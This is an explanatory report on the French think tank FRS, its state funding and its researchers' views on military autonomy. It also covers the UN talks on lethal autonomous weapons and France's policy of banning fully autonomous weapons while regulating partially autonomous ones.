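# The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique on military autonomy and lethal autonomous weapons

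## Background: the foundation, the vocabulary and the UN talks

The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS) is a French think tank that works on defence and international security. Its researchers have written about drones, military robots and weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement, often in studies that the French armed forces ministry paid for. Diplomats call such weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, or SALA in French), and states have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In those talks, France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts some partly autonomous ones. To compare this policy with the researchers' views, readers need to know who pays for the research and who is responsible for it.

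### Who pays for the research

The FRS is legally a private foundation "recognised as being of public utility", a status the French state granted by decree on 26 February 1993. Its offices are in Levallois-Perret, just outside Paris. The International Astronautical Federation's member profile, *Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique*, lists 71 researchers, of whom 26 are permanent, so most of the people who may publish under the foundation's name are not permanent staff.

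The foundation is largely state-funded. The Cour des comptes, France's public audit court, put its budget at €4 million and its staff at 32 people, with the armed forces ministry supplying half the funds, according to a summary of the court's report in Theatrum Belli's *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées*. Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations, has twice that budget and gets most of it from private sources. The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique's accounts for 2024 list a subsidy of €1,225,000 from the ministry, two-thirds of all its subsidies. The prime minister's services gave €233,100, and the foreign and interior ministries gave €130,000 between them. Taiwan's representative office, the Korea Foundation and the Japanese foreign ministry together gave about €249,000. The foundation ended the year with a deficit of €220,185, about ten times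 that of 2023.

The foundation also sells research to the ministry, on top of the subsidy. If half of a €4 million budget comes from the ministry and €1.2 million of that is subsidy, contracts would bring in about €0.8 million a year, though the court's estimate and the 2024 accounts may not match exactly. The ministry awards small consultancies directly, puts single studies out to tender, and commissions "observatories", contracts under which the winner follows one theme for a year and the ministry can extend the work. The FRS won an observatory on multilateralism in the Indo-Pacific in February 2026, for €606,855, according to BOAMP's *Avis d'attribution de marché* (2026), a notice in the official bulletin of public contracts. It won another in May, on deterrence, for €249,345, BOAMP also reported. Each attracted two bids, and the ministry weighted quality at 70 per cent and price at 30.

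Neither contract concerns robots, but they show how steady the relationship is. According to Theatrum Belli's summary, the audit court complained that these arrangements are slow, burdensome to administer and bad for the institutes' stability, and it suggested longer-term funding, perhaps with no fixed purpose. The ministry chooses many of the questions, but none of this is evidence that it dictates conclusions. The government said in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the ministry had made the studies it orders from the FRS, Ifri and similar institutes more forward-looking so that they would inform its own thinking more directly.

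### The Observatoire des conflits futurs

Of these contracts, the Observatoire des conflits futurs (observatory on future conflicts) matters most here because the FRS shares it with Ifri. Geo4i, an imagery-analysis firm, was also a partner at an earlier stage. According to Ifri's *Observatory on Future Conflicts*, the army, navy and air force headquarters supervise the project. They want an independent view of how armed conflict may change up to 2035 and recommendations for adapting their forces, delivered through publications and seminars. The project also aims to develop a new generation of strategic thinkers by hiring junior researchers. Philippe Gros of the FRS and Elie Tenenbaum of Ifri manage it.

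The ministry signed a new contract for the observatory on 23 December 2024, with the FRS as lead partner and Ifri as the other member. Theirs was the only bid, according to BOAMP's *Avis d'attribution de marché* (2025). The contract covers twelve months from January 2025 and renews itself twice unless the ministry objects, which would take it to the start of 2028. The ceiling is €1,125,000 before tax. (One field of the notice has €1,350,000 instead, which is exactly the same sum with 20 per cent VAT on top.)

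The FRS and Ifri share a contract, but not necessarily opinions. Ifri lists its own papers under the observatory's name, written by Ifri people on subjects such as new anti-aircraft threats and France's bases overseas. Laure de Rochegonde's 2022 paper is one of these, so it is an observatory paper but not an FRS text. In April 2023, the foreign affairs committee of the lower house invited Gros and Ifri's Léo Péria-Peigné to speak about new weapons, both as members of the observatory. Each made his own statement (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2023), and Gros introduced his list of spending priorities with the words "à mes yeux" ("in my view").

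The same caution applies inside the foundation. Its longest treatment of the subject is *Les systèmes automatisés vont-ils redéfinir la nature du combat terrestre ?* (will automated systems redefine the nature of land combat?), by Fouillet, Lassalle and Patry (2020). They wrote it under a different contract, the Army 2035 observatory, which the FRS ran with the consultancy Eurocrise. The two contracts are easy to confuse, but the Ministère des Armées listed them separately in its 2020 programme, *Etudes prospectives et stratégiques*. In their foreword, they state that the analysis represents only their own views, not those of the Army, any body within the ministry, or the foundation.

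Disclaimers like this are routine. This one means that the study neither previews Army policy, even though the Army ordered and paid for it, nor sets out the foundation's doctrine, even though the foundation's name is on the cover. References to "the FRS position" on autonomous weapons usually describe what one or two researchers thought in a particular year, when writing for a particular customer.

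### Remote control, automation, autonomy

Fouillet and colleagues begin by clarifying terms, because people use "drone", "robot" and "autonomous system" loosely for machines that work in different ways. Their distinctions are easiest to see in ordinary military equipment.

A person directs a remote-controlled system from a distance, as when a soldier watches through a bomb-disposal robot's camera and steers it up to a suspicious package. An automated system carries out a preprogrammed action without an operator's intervention. For example, a reconnaissance drone might fly a list of waypoints and return, keeping to the same route even if the situation on the ground has changed. An autonomous system also has no operator, but it can make some choices, within limits, by observing its surroundings and adapting to events. A driverless supply vehicle that finds its way around a fallen tree would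 be autonomous.

The authors then set out a scale of five levels, which Patry had used in an FRS paper of 2018:

| Level | What the machine does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows a human pilot, who watches it directly or through video | Automated |
| 2 | Follows a human pilot, with automatic help in navigation | Automated |
| 3 | Navigates a preprogrammed route without human intervention | Automated |
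| 4 | Senses obstacles and manoeuvres to avoid them | Autonomous |
| 5 | Uses onboard computing, communication links and positioning sensors to "take decisions" | Autonomous |

The scale does not quite match the definitions. The definitions give the bomb-disposal robot its own category, but the table lists it among the automated systems. More importantly, the levels mostly describe movement, and none depends on who picks the target. A supply truck carrying only rations can be level 4, while an anti-personnel mine, which kills with no operator present, would count as merely automated because it makes no choices.

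The engineering sense of "autonomous" therefore does not settle what a lethal autonomous weapon is, and states have never agreed on a definition. The difficulty is partly technical, since autonomy comes in degrees and a weapon may steer autonomously but not fire autonomously. The main difficulty is that a treaty's prohibitions or restrictions will apply only to weapons that meet the definition, and governments know which of their own systems are borderline.

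The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 180 organisations, prefers a wide definition. According to Bannenberg (2022), in *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, it wants rules for every weapon that detects and engages a target on the basis of sensor data, without a person directly doing so. That would include defensive guns that navies have had on their ships for decades, though the Campaign would regulate many such weapons and ban only some. At the other extreme, a definition limited to machines entirely free of human command covers very little that any army says it wants, so armies would give up little under a ban. Fouillet and colleagues lean towards the wide definition in their summary, which describes lethal autonomous weapons that the United States, China, Russia and Israel are preparing to deploy "under human supervision". The French government distinguishes between full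 and partial autonomy. Two French texts can therefore use the same abbreviation, SALA, for different machines, and may appear to disagree only because their definitions differ.

The UN's experts had not settled what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) either. In 2019 they recorded only that a common understanding of the concepts and characteristics "could aid" further work, according to Digital Watch's overview of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Five years later, a characterisation of LAWS was still among the items in their provisional draft.

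### How the Geneva talks work, and how they stalled

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The framework convention has few rules about particular weapons; most of those are in its five protocols. Bannenberg, a researcher at GRIP, a peace research group in Brussels, lists their subjects: fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States can add a protocol when a new kind of weapon causes concern, so the convention seemed a natural place to address autonomous weapons. The member states, or "High Contracting Parties", meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years.

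They took up the subject in 2013, when the annual meeting gave its chair a mandate to convene an informal meeting of experts. Three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They produced reports but had no further powers. In December 2016 the fifth review conference formalised the work by creating an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts, under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. "Open-ended" means that every member state may take part. According to Digital Watch, non-member states, international organisations and NGOs may also attend. The "experts" are mostly government delegations. The decision provided for ten days of meetings in 2017, with the first session dependent on funding, but the group met for only one week, in November.

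The consensus rule has shaped the talks ever since. A decision passes if no state objects, and a majority cannot outvote an objector. In the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2017), the report of that year's meeting of member states, the parties specified that the group would conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. In a small example of how consensus works, the delegations at the same meeting could not agree on a revised agenda proposed by the president and fell back on the version from August.

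The group still reached consensus on some general statements. In 2017 it agreed that international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. In 2018 it drew up a set of possible principles, and in 2019 it added one more, on the interaction between people and machines. The annual meeting endorsed the eleven guiding principles that November. Under these principles, for example, people must retain responsibility for decisions to use a weapon, and states should assess risks while they design and test these systems. The principles are not binding, and they neither define nor ban lethal autonomous weapons.

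The delegations found it harder to agree on what to do next. By 2018 they had four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, or no further measures, on the view that existing law was sufficient. They considered the same four again in 2019 without reaching agreement. The group's 2020 round, which ran until April 2021, ended with a summary in the chair's name because the delegations could not agree on a substantive report. The group held three more sessions between August and December 2021. According to Digital Watch, it again failed to reach consensus, this time on how to reflect its deliberations and what to recommend.

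That left the sixth review conference, from 13 to 17 December 2021, with little to build on. Supporters of a treaty wanted a negotiating mandate, which would have moved states from exchanging views to drafting binding rules, but the conference did not adopt one. Bannenberg mainly blames the United States and Russia, which he says used the consensus rule as a veto while a majority was ready to go ahead. He also names India and Israel among the states that had blocked an agreement in the group. He argues for a treaty outside the convention and relies heavily on campaigners' reports of the meetings, so his view of who was most to blame calls for some caution, though the outcome is not in dispute.

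Bannenberg's comparison with earlier weapons is more informative. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines moved their efforts outside the convention after one failed review conference in 1996, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did the same in 2006. Each group had a treaty open for signature within about two years. For autonomous weapons, Bannenberg counts two failed conferences, in 2016 and 2021. Counting 2016 as a failure is debatable, because that conference created the group in which the talks have taken place. In December 2021 the states agreed only to extend that group's work for another year.

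## What FRS researchers say about autonomy in war

FRS researchers wrote about military autonomy throughout the Geneva talks, but the three most relevant texts were written for readers outside those talks. Frédéric Coste studied public opinion under a public contract, Fouillet and colleagues advised the Army, and Philippe Gros briefed members of parliament before a vote on military spending. They set out to learn what autonomous weapons would mean for French forces, and how soon, rather than to decide whether states should ban them.

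### Public acceptance of armed drones

In January 2014 the French and British defence ministers signed a letter of intent on a joint combat drone, and Dassault Aviation and BAE Systems took on a two-year feasibility study. Coste (2014), in *Impacts des UCAV (Unmanned Air Combat Vehicle) à l'horizon 2025-2035*, asked what might affect public acceptance of such aircraft in the two countries. He delivered the report that July, a year after the contract for it began. IRSEM, the French defence ministry's strategic research institute, hosts it on its website.

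Coste takes a sociological approach, looking at how people regard violence and death, how far they trust the armed forces and science, what they think of robots, and how the media show war. He argues that armies should care about all this because public opinion puts pressure on politicians, and because soldiers come from the same society, so an unpopular weapon could damage their self-image and make recruitment harder.

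Coste expected robots to move beyond the "dull, dirty and dangerous" jobs that first justified them, and in some cases to replace people simply because they did the work better. Engineers were concentrating on arming drones and making them more autonomous, and he thought these advances were among the most likely to affect public attitudes. He assumed from the start that the controversy would last.

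The debate has continued, but its subject has shifted from arming drones to autonomy. In their July 2026 report, *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc recount that France hesitated for years over arming its large surveillance drones, partly on legal and ethical grounds. It armed them only in 2019 and first deployed armed ones in the Sahel in 2021. The senators now treat the question of arming drones as closed.

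### Foreign doctrine and the year 2040

The Army asked Fouillet and colleagues whether automated systems would change the nature of land combat by 2035. They surveyed the doctrine of five foreign armies, worked out how French forces might use such machines, and then considered how to fight an enemy who had many of them. They introduced Patry's five-level scale to make the analysis easier but never applied its levels. They also used "automated" and "autonomous" loosely. For example, they classed supply robots that find their own way as automated.

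| Country | Documents | Timetable | Intended role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint robotics concept (2016), Army robotics strategy (2017), defence AI strategy (2018) | Large fleets by 2020–2025, swarms by 2030–2035, autonomous systems central by 2040 | Eventually every function, with a person still in the loop |
| China | National AI plan (2017) | Swarming technology by 2030–2035, massed autonomous swarms from 2040 | Cheap machines to saturate the battlefield; published doctrine does not mention ethical limits |
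| Russia | Military doctrine (2014), General Gerasimov's speeches (2018–2019) | Digital networks from 2020 to 2040, autonomous robot units from 2040 | Pinning the enemy at the front while airborne troops strike in depth |
| Israel | Ground forces plan (2016) | No precise dates | Strike swarms, with an operator who steps in only for the decision to fire |
| Canada | Two studies of the future army (2014, 2015) | Forecasts to 2050, with a turning point around 2040 | Support and logistics; no lethal autonomous systems |

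Most of these timetables depend on swarming. The machines in a swarm coordinate among themselves, whereas each machine in a fleet is linked to an operator. The researchers also described a mixed form, in which a person controls a few "mother" drones that launch and direct swarms of "daughters". They expected automated machines to assist soldiers until armies mastered swarming, around 2040. After that, autonomous machines could carry out whole missions.

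The survey acknowledges that these dates are weak. It assumes that technology and production will develop as each army's doctrine says, and it leaves out delays, budget cuts, policy changes and technical breakthroughs. It therefore records what general staffs hoped for in about 2018. Some of its material is also second-hand. The Chinese material comes largely from an American think-tank study and a report to NATO's parliamentary assembly, and part of the Russian material comes from a magazine article. The survey also notes that its phases resemble those in the American roadmap, so the apparent agreement on 2040 may owe a good deal to American planners.

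### A limited role in French forces

For France, Fouillet and colleagues expected limited use up to 2035. The government had come out against lethal autonomous weapons. Army doctrine put people at the centre of operations, partly because French troops often work among civilians, whereas Russia aimed to take soldiers out of danger. Scorpion, the programme that supplies the Army's new networked vehicles, also made no provision for armed robots. Fouillet and colleagues therefore did not expect the Army to adopt machines such as Nexter's Optio-X20, a ground robot with a 20 mm cannon, although French industry was already evaluating it.

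That left reconnaissance, command, help for troops in contact with the enemy, and logistics. Soldiers would pilot reconnaissance drones and interpret the images, while supply robots would find their own way under light supervision. The Army had ordered five "robot mules" for trials that year.

FRS researchers also argue that automatically showing every unit's position on a shared map can both help and constrain a small unit. The unit knows more, gets artillery support faster and can act more independently, but theatre headquarters sees the same map and can intervene in its decisions. Orders that used to pass from one person to another now go through an interface that has already selected the information and may propose a list of options. If the enemy jams the network, command could break down altogether. Human control can therefore weaken even when no machine chooses a target, a possibility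 that definitions of autonomous weapons do not cover.

### Answering autonomy with autonomy

In discussing the enemy, the FRS researchers expected a single operator to control between six and twenty drones at once by 2035. One of their examples, taken from Patry, is a US Marine Corps project for one person to control a group of fifteen drones and loitering munitions (flying bombs that circle until they find a target). Cheap machines in such numbers would make attrition central to land warfare again, because an attacker who loses only hardware can keep attacking.

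French troops could hide, spread out or fight back, but the authors found a drawback in every means of fighting back:

- Jamming was the most effective, but troops would probably have to manage without their own drones while it lasted.
- Vehicle-mounted guns were indispensable for an immediate response, but they would use a lot of ammunition and struggle against small robots in large numbers.
- Cyberattacks might not work, and tactical units had no cyber specialists.
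- Nets and interceptor drones would be too slow if a person had to steer them or approve each shot.
- Lasers and microwave weapons would do the job, but the authors did not expect even the United States to deploy them before 2040.

FRS researchers concluded that only autonomous processing could make up for an enemy's autonomy. In the long run, France could keep automation limited, mass automated machines into a defensive dome over its troops, or add some lethal autonomous weapons under strict control. The researchers judged that only the last two options would keep French forces competitive, and suggested three ways to start: cheap drones that fly around a vehicle as a screen, like a helicopter's decoys; autonomous weapons that attack only other robots; and "bridge systems" that an operator could switch to autonomous mode for a set time, place and purpose, and switch off at any moment.

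The study starts from France's refusal of autonomous weapons and ends by recommending defensive robots with "limited and controlled" autonomy. It considers these positions consistent because a person delegates the autonomy and can take it back. It also warns that ethical principles should not stop France from preparing for enemies who have fewer scruples. By the study's own definitions, however, a bridge system would be an autonomous weapon while its autonomy was switched on.

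They go further in a footnote about the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun made by Samsung. They think that on a clear front line, if commanders regard anything beyond a certain limit as hostile, the gun could fire by itself without raising an ethical problem. But a wounded soldier, someone trying to surrender or a lost civilian could also be beyond that limit, and the law of war protects all of them, so the ethical problem remains. The case for weapons that attack only robots is stronger, but it depends on the machine reliably telling robots from people, and the researchers make it conditional on operational tests.

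Their other recommendations were more conventional. They wanted the Army to write a doctrine for automated and autonomous systems, with legal limits similar to rules of engagement. They also wanted it to build a short-range air defence with a layer designed for unmanned machines, and to give combat companies selective jammers. The Army would recruit soldiers with mechanical and computing skills, train units with robots at its combat training centres, and teach commanders to carry on when the network fails.

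### Gros on mass, data and the nature of war

Gros spoke at a parliamentary hearing on 13 April 2023, just over a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as members prepared for the 2024–2030 military spending bill. His statement, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2023), is an expert's judgement, with no study method to examine.

He worried most that the French armed forces had every kind of capability but too little of each. He thought they should base their plans on a high-intensity war against an equal opponent, fought in a small coalition without the Americans. France would then need a few very sophisticated weapons to break through enemy defences and many cheaper ones to provide mass. He saw low-cost autonomous systems as one of the main ways to get that mass. He suggested judging weapons partly by whether they force an opponent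 to spend more on defending against them than they cost, as when Ukraine had to fire expensive missiles at Russia's cheap Iranian-made drones.

Gros was more cautious about what the machines could do by themselves. Artificial intelligence was already helping armed forces sort through the growing mass of data they collect, but supporting decisions and piloting autonomous systems remained harder, because military missions are complex and there is often too little data to train the software. He thought new weapons would change how people wage war but not its underlying nature, and that the phrase "game changer" was overused. His list of spending priorities included cheap autonomous systems only "with caution".

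### The forecasts after four years of war in Ukraine

The mass that Fouillet and colleagues expected by 2035 arrived about ten years early. In *La guerre des drones*, the summary of their report, the senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) attribute 80 per cent of Russian losses in Ukraine to drones. They report that Ukraine made around 4.5 million drones in 2025, could make more than 10 million in 2026, and uses up to 15,000 a day. The 2020 work was right about attrition, and Gros was right about cheap mass. The senators also found that defenders in the Red Sea and in the 2026 fighting with Iran spent far more on interception than attackers spent on drones.

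The 2020 study was less accurate about how mass would come about. It linked mass to automation, with each operator handling many machines. But many of the drones in Ukraine are first-person-view models, which a pilot flies through video goggles. These are at level 1, the lowest, on Patry's scale. They became so numerous because of price and production, which a survey of great-power doctrine was poorly suited to examine. The assumption that nothing would disturb the timetables also weakened the study's forecasts. The French general staff now estimates that an innovation at the front spreads or meets a countermeasure in about six weeks.

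Autonomy is still advancing, and jamming is one of the main reasons. The senators describe a strip about 20 kilometres wide along the front where anything that moves may come under fire within moments, so only drones and robots can operate there. Jamming blocks almost all radio links and satellite navigation in this zone. Engineers have responded with satellite links, drones that trail a cable, and software that can complete the mission when the operator loses contact. Fouillet and colleagues had ranked jamming as the best French defence, while noting that newer machines might work without a signal. Ukraine suggests that jamming's advantage is temporary, because greater reliance on it gives the enemy more reason to build autonomous weapons.

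The evidence on ground robots is mixed. The 2020 paper predicted that logistics would change most and that ground robots would develop more slowly than flying ones, and both forecasts have held up. Ukraine's ground robots mainly carry supplies, and Kyiv planned to buy 25,000 remotely operated ones in the first half of 2026. Thierry Berthier, a drone specialist who wrote to the senators, says flying drones almost always win against ground robots. He recommends sending interceptor drones along to protect the robots, an idea close to the protective screen that Fouillet and colleagues proposed.

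In April 2026 President Zelensky announced the first battle won entirely by robotic systems. This is a wartime leader's claim, and it means that no Ukrainian soldiers took part on the ground. The machines may not have chosen their own targets, since people can operate robots from a distance.

French preparations against drones are well behind. At the end of 2024 the armed forces had 31 counter-drone systems and 150 jamming rifles, and the senators still consider protection for units on the move inadequate, six years after the Army received a study recommending such protection. France received its first operational laser prototype in 2024 or 2025, sooner than that study foresaw. Gros, who expected lasers to help against small drones in the short term, was more accurate, though a prototype is still far from equipping an army.

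Gros's point about data has also held up, although some of the shortage is self-inflicted. The ministry's artificial intelligence agency told the senators that its systems depend on the quantity and quality of their training data. Yet operators often erase the flights and images that French training drones record every day, and agency staff sometimes have to travel to units to collect data by hand. Poor data can be worse than too little. The senators cautiously mention reports that errors by the American targeting system Maven led to the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Software is already useful for narrower tasks, such as navigating by landmarks or guiding a munition in its last seconds, which fits Gros's view that complex missions are the hard part.

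His claim about the nature of war is harder to test because it depends on how one defines that nature. The war in Ukraine has changed how armies move, hide and supply themselves, but it remains a contest between two sides that keep adapting to each other, as in the six-week cycle.

France's plans have moved beyond the limited model of 2020. The Pendragon project aims to field an experimental robotic combat unit by 2027, with about twenty air and ground machines that cooperate autonomously. Its funding after that is uncertain. The senators want to go much further and make robots, drones and artificial intelligence the backbone of France's conventional forces. They would not rule out any research, at least for defensive purposes, and they accept that a person may be "on the loop", which means the person sets limits beforehand and can stop the machine but does not approve each shot. They also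 argue that when robots fight robots, the question of lethal force against people no longer directly arises. Fouillet and colleagues made a similar argument in 2020.

The agreement carries some weight because the senators' list of witnesses includes an Ifri researcher but nobody from the FRS. But most of the other witnesses came from the armed forces or from companies that sell drones and defences against them, and both groups have an interest in more robots. Cédric Perrin, who chairs the senators' committee, also objected to one of their arguments. They had pointed out that "fire-and-forget" missiles already pursue a target without further human help. Perrin replied that such a missile's target is fixed at launch, whereas a loitering munition can turn back and choose another.

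## The French government's line between full and partial autonomy

In 2018 President Macron said that a human being must give the green light to fire, "because you need someone to take responsibility for it" (Jeangène Vilmer 2021, *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*). Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, promised in a speech at Saclay, near Paris, on 5 April 2019 that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". Neither statement identified which machines France was giving up. In January 2020 Parly referred the question to the Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body that reports to the minister. French policy is still based on the committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (29 April 2021).

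### Where the Committee drew the line

The Committee started from the premise that no machine makes its own rules as a person can. People write the rules in any autonomous system's software, including any rule that lets it disregard the others. The Committee therefore used "autonomous" in the robotics sense, much as Fouillet and colleagues had in 2020. But Fouillet and colleagues would call any machine that adapts to its surroundings autonomous, while the Committee calls an armed machine only partially autonomous as long as it cannot leave the framework its commanders set.

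The Committee defines a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one whose programming allows it to change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework of use, particularly the rules for engaging targets. The weapon must also be able to compute decisions to act without human commanders assessing the situation.

Commanders using a partially autonomous weapon first assess the situation. They then take responsibility for assigning the machine tasks such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets, within limits of time and space. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure, misuse, and commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and report.

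The French government classes a weapon as partially autonomous if it can choose a target and fire by itself but only within mission limits set by a human, and as fully autonomous if it can change those limits without approval. For example, a commander might send a loitering munition to destroy armoured vehicles in one valley within the next hour. If it finds a tank and dives on it without asking anyone, it is partially autonomous. If its software also allows it to move on to the next valley or start attacking lorries without approval, it is fully autonomous. A 2020 parliamentary report by two deputies, Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay, had used a wider definition, which covered any weapon that chooses and engages a target by itself in a changing environment and would therefore include both versions of the munition.

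The Committee excluded naval mines and proximity fuzes altogether because it considered them merely automated, reacting to an object in one fixed way. It also excluded remotely operated weapons, and software that only helps people decide, even when that software identifies targets.

The Committee weakened the line in one passage, where it did not rule out exceptional cases in which commanders might accept the advantage gained from a weapon that overrode its specifications. It therefore asked for technical certification and built-in design limits, so that the distinction would not depend only on people using the weapon properly.

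### The case for the distinction

The argument against full autonomy is mostly about command. A soldier who opens fire answers to an officer, the officer answers to a government, and the courts can hold liable both the leader and the person who carried out the order. A weapon that rewrites its own mission breaks that chain of command at the point where someone may die. The Committee argued that such a weapon also conflicts with a constitutional principle that the authorities must be free to direct the armed forces.

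The Committee also had a legal doubt, which was that programmers would have to encode judgements that soldiers themselves do not make consistently, such as what to do about an armed person with an adult's build and childlike features. Its moral concern was that handing the decision to a machine would go against soldiers' commitments to honour, dignity, humanity and restraint in using force, so much that it might cause an "identity crisis" in the ranks. The Committee wanted France to refuse to use, manufacture or export such weapons, but to continue research, partly so that French forces could defend themselves against an enemy who had them.

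These objections are much weaker when an officer has set the target, the place and the time. There are also strong military reasons to let a machine act within those limits. Missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or a swarm of small armed drones, may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. The American Phalanx gun already detects, classifies and engages threats to a warship without human intervention once the crew has switched it on. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would take such defences away from the navies that rely on them, and few of those navies would sign it. The best argument for the French line is that it forbids the loss of command while still letting armies act as fast as they need to.

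The permission comes with conditions, and many of them fall on commanders:

- For every mission they must define the target, the limits of time and space, the constraints and the rules of engagement.
- Only the chain of command may change the targets during a mission or cancel it.
- In an emergency the chain of command must still explicitly approve any new framework before the weapon works under it.
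- One weapon may not give another a mission outside the original framework unless the chain of command has approved it.
- Commanders must evaluate the consequences of every lethal action.

The Committee also called for training at all levels, legal checks throughout a weapon's life, a formal record of who is responsible for what, and emergency shutdown where necessary. It warned that weapons that keep learning during a mission might behave unexpectedly outside their intended use, and it asked for clearly specified conditions for such learning. According to Jeangène Vilmer, the Committee's conditions also mean that nothing a weapon learns during a mission should be used to program new tasks without human involvement.

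### From an opinion to a draft treaty

Five months later, the French government used the distinction in a working paper for the Geneva talks, *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021). It proposed that states commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that they regulate partially autonomous ones through national measures. The government credited the Committee's recommendations, but its list of forbidden acts did not mention exports. The paper did not say whether the result should be a treaty.

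By 2024 the French government supported an additional protocol to the CCW. Its submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), attached a set of elements for the protocol that France had drawn up with Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway. Diplomats call the scheme a two-tier approach.

| Tier | Weapons | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
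| Banned | Lethal autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot tell civilians and the wounded from combatants; whose effects people cannot limit, anticipate and control; that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering; or that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Prohibition |
| Regulated | Other lethal weapons that, once activated, identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention | Legal assessment, testing, training, safeguards, human control, and limits on targets, duration, area and scale |
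| Not covered | Remotely piloted weapons, automated weapons, and weapons with autonomy only in low-level functions such as holding altitude | No new rules |

Three of the four prohibitions repeat existing law, since the seven states note that weapons that cannot comply with the law of war are already prohibited in effect. The fourth is new and covers weapons outside human control. The text defines these, much as the Committee does, as weapons that can set their own objectives or change their programme or mission without human validation.

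The vocabulary did change. The Committee applied the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" only to the forbidden kind. In the 2024 text the term covers both tiers, and the test for whether a weapon falls within the treaty's scope is close to the one campaigners use. France and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest about which weapons need rules, but they still disagree about how many to ban and how tightly to regulate the rest.

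In the regulated tier, people must understand a weapon well enough to predict and explain its behaviour. They must set a mission limited in time, space and objectives, monitor the weapon's reliability, and approve any substantial change. They must also be able to judge whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians, is proportionate and includes proper precautions, so that they can "take critical decisions over the use of force".

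It is unclear when that critical decision has to be made. Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*, a report for the National Assembly, took French policy to mean that the final decision to engage stays with a person. But both the Committee and the government list engagement among the tasks that commanders may assign to the machine. In an amendment to the same resolution, Constance Le Grip, a deputy from President Macron's party, gave a reading closer to their texts, in which stricter control beforehand permits more autonomy afterwards. On her reading, an officer could make the critical decision well before the weapon finds a target.

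### Does the ban cover any weapon that anyone wants?

The obvious objection is that France has renounced weapons no army was asking for, and has made the ones armies do want look respectable by comparison. Jeangène Vilmer, who sat on the Ethics Committee and ran the ministry's research institute IRSEM, raised this objection in a personal capacity and called it "a legitimate concern". He replied that the Committee had not meant to legitimise anything. He argued that people tend to treat autonomy as all or nothing, when in practice armies add it by degrees, and that the category of partial autonomy directs attention to the weapons that matter, which may or may not be acceptable depending on the conditions.

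That defends the partial autonomy category well but does little to defend the full autonomy one. Jeangène Vilmer also wrote that nobody wants a fully autonomous weapon, because an unpredictable one would be militarily useless. The weapons he said might count as partially autonomous already existed: the Israeli Harop and Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munitions, and the American drone ship Sea Hunter. French forces already use such systems too, with some autonomy under human control, according to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones*, a summary of the July 2026 Senate report.

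The Defence Ethics Committee gave a better answer when it said it saw no reason to assume that terrorist groups, or states with different values, would refrain from acquiring fully autonomous weapons, whatever the danger to civilians or even to their own troops. If the Committee is right, a ban has a purpose, though the groups and states of most concern are also the least likely to obey it. The Committee noted a further difficulty in a footnote, which is that some experts regard a machine that modifies its own programming as a contradiction in terms, because a person must have programmed it to do so. Those experts go too far, because software that keeps learning during a mission can drift beyond what its designers intended. The banned class therefore need not be empty, though it does seem to be very small.

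Pribetich, a Socialist deputy, also objected to the French criterion, which he found excessively formal and easy to get round. States could build weapons that stay just inside the limit and switch them to a higher degree of autonomy once a war began, much as a country can stop just short of building a nuclear weapon. This is a stronger criticism than the charge of emptiness, because it holds even if everyone agrees on the definition. The Committee's demand for built-in safeguards partly answers it, but foreign inspectors would find a software safeguard hard to verify, and its owner may be able to remove it easily. Pribetich preferred to judge whether human control is real by asking how much the operator knows, how long there is to intervene, and whether the operator can stop the weapon. Those are better questions, but a treaty would still need a threshold for each, and states could build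 weapons that stay just inside those too.

The lower boundary has received less attention but may matter as much. The Committee used the Phalanx gun to illustrate the problems of responsibility that partial autonomy raises, while Jeangène Vilmer classed some air-defence systems as merely automated. The 2024 proposal would exclude merely automated weapons from the treaty. Pribetich told colleagues that a remotely guided missile was partially autonomous, although the Committee had excluded remotely operated weapons.

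### Why France stays with the CCW

France voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023, along with 151 other countries. Weeks later Fortin, Jeannerod and colleagues, writing for four organisations in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, urged the French government to back treaty negotiations outside the CCW. Like Bannenberg, they blamed vetoes under its consensus rule, naming Russia and India, and argued that only another forum could produce strong rules soon.

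The government disagreed, arguing in its 2024 submission that the CCW balances military needs against humanitarian ones, brings together lawyers, soldiers, engineers and diplomats, and can add protocols. Its main reason was the CCW's membership. France's *Working Paper* (2024), circulated in Geneva that November, called the CCW the only forum where states could agree on universally accepted measures, which the countries likely to build these weapons would apply.

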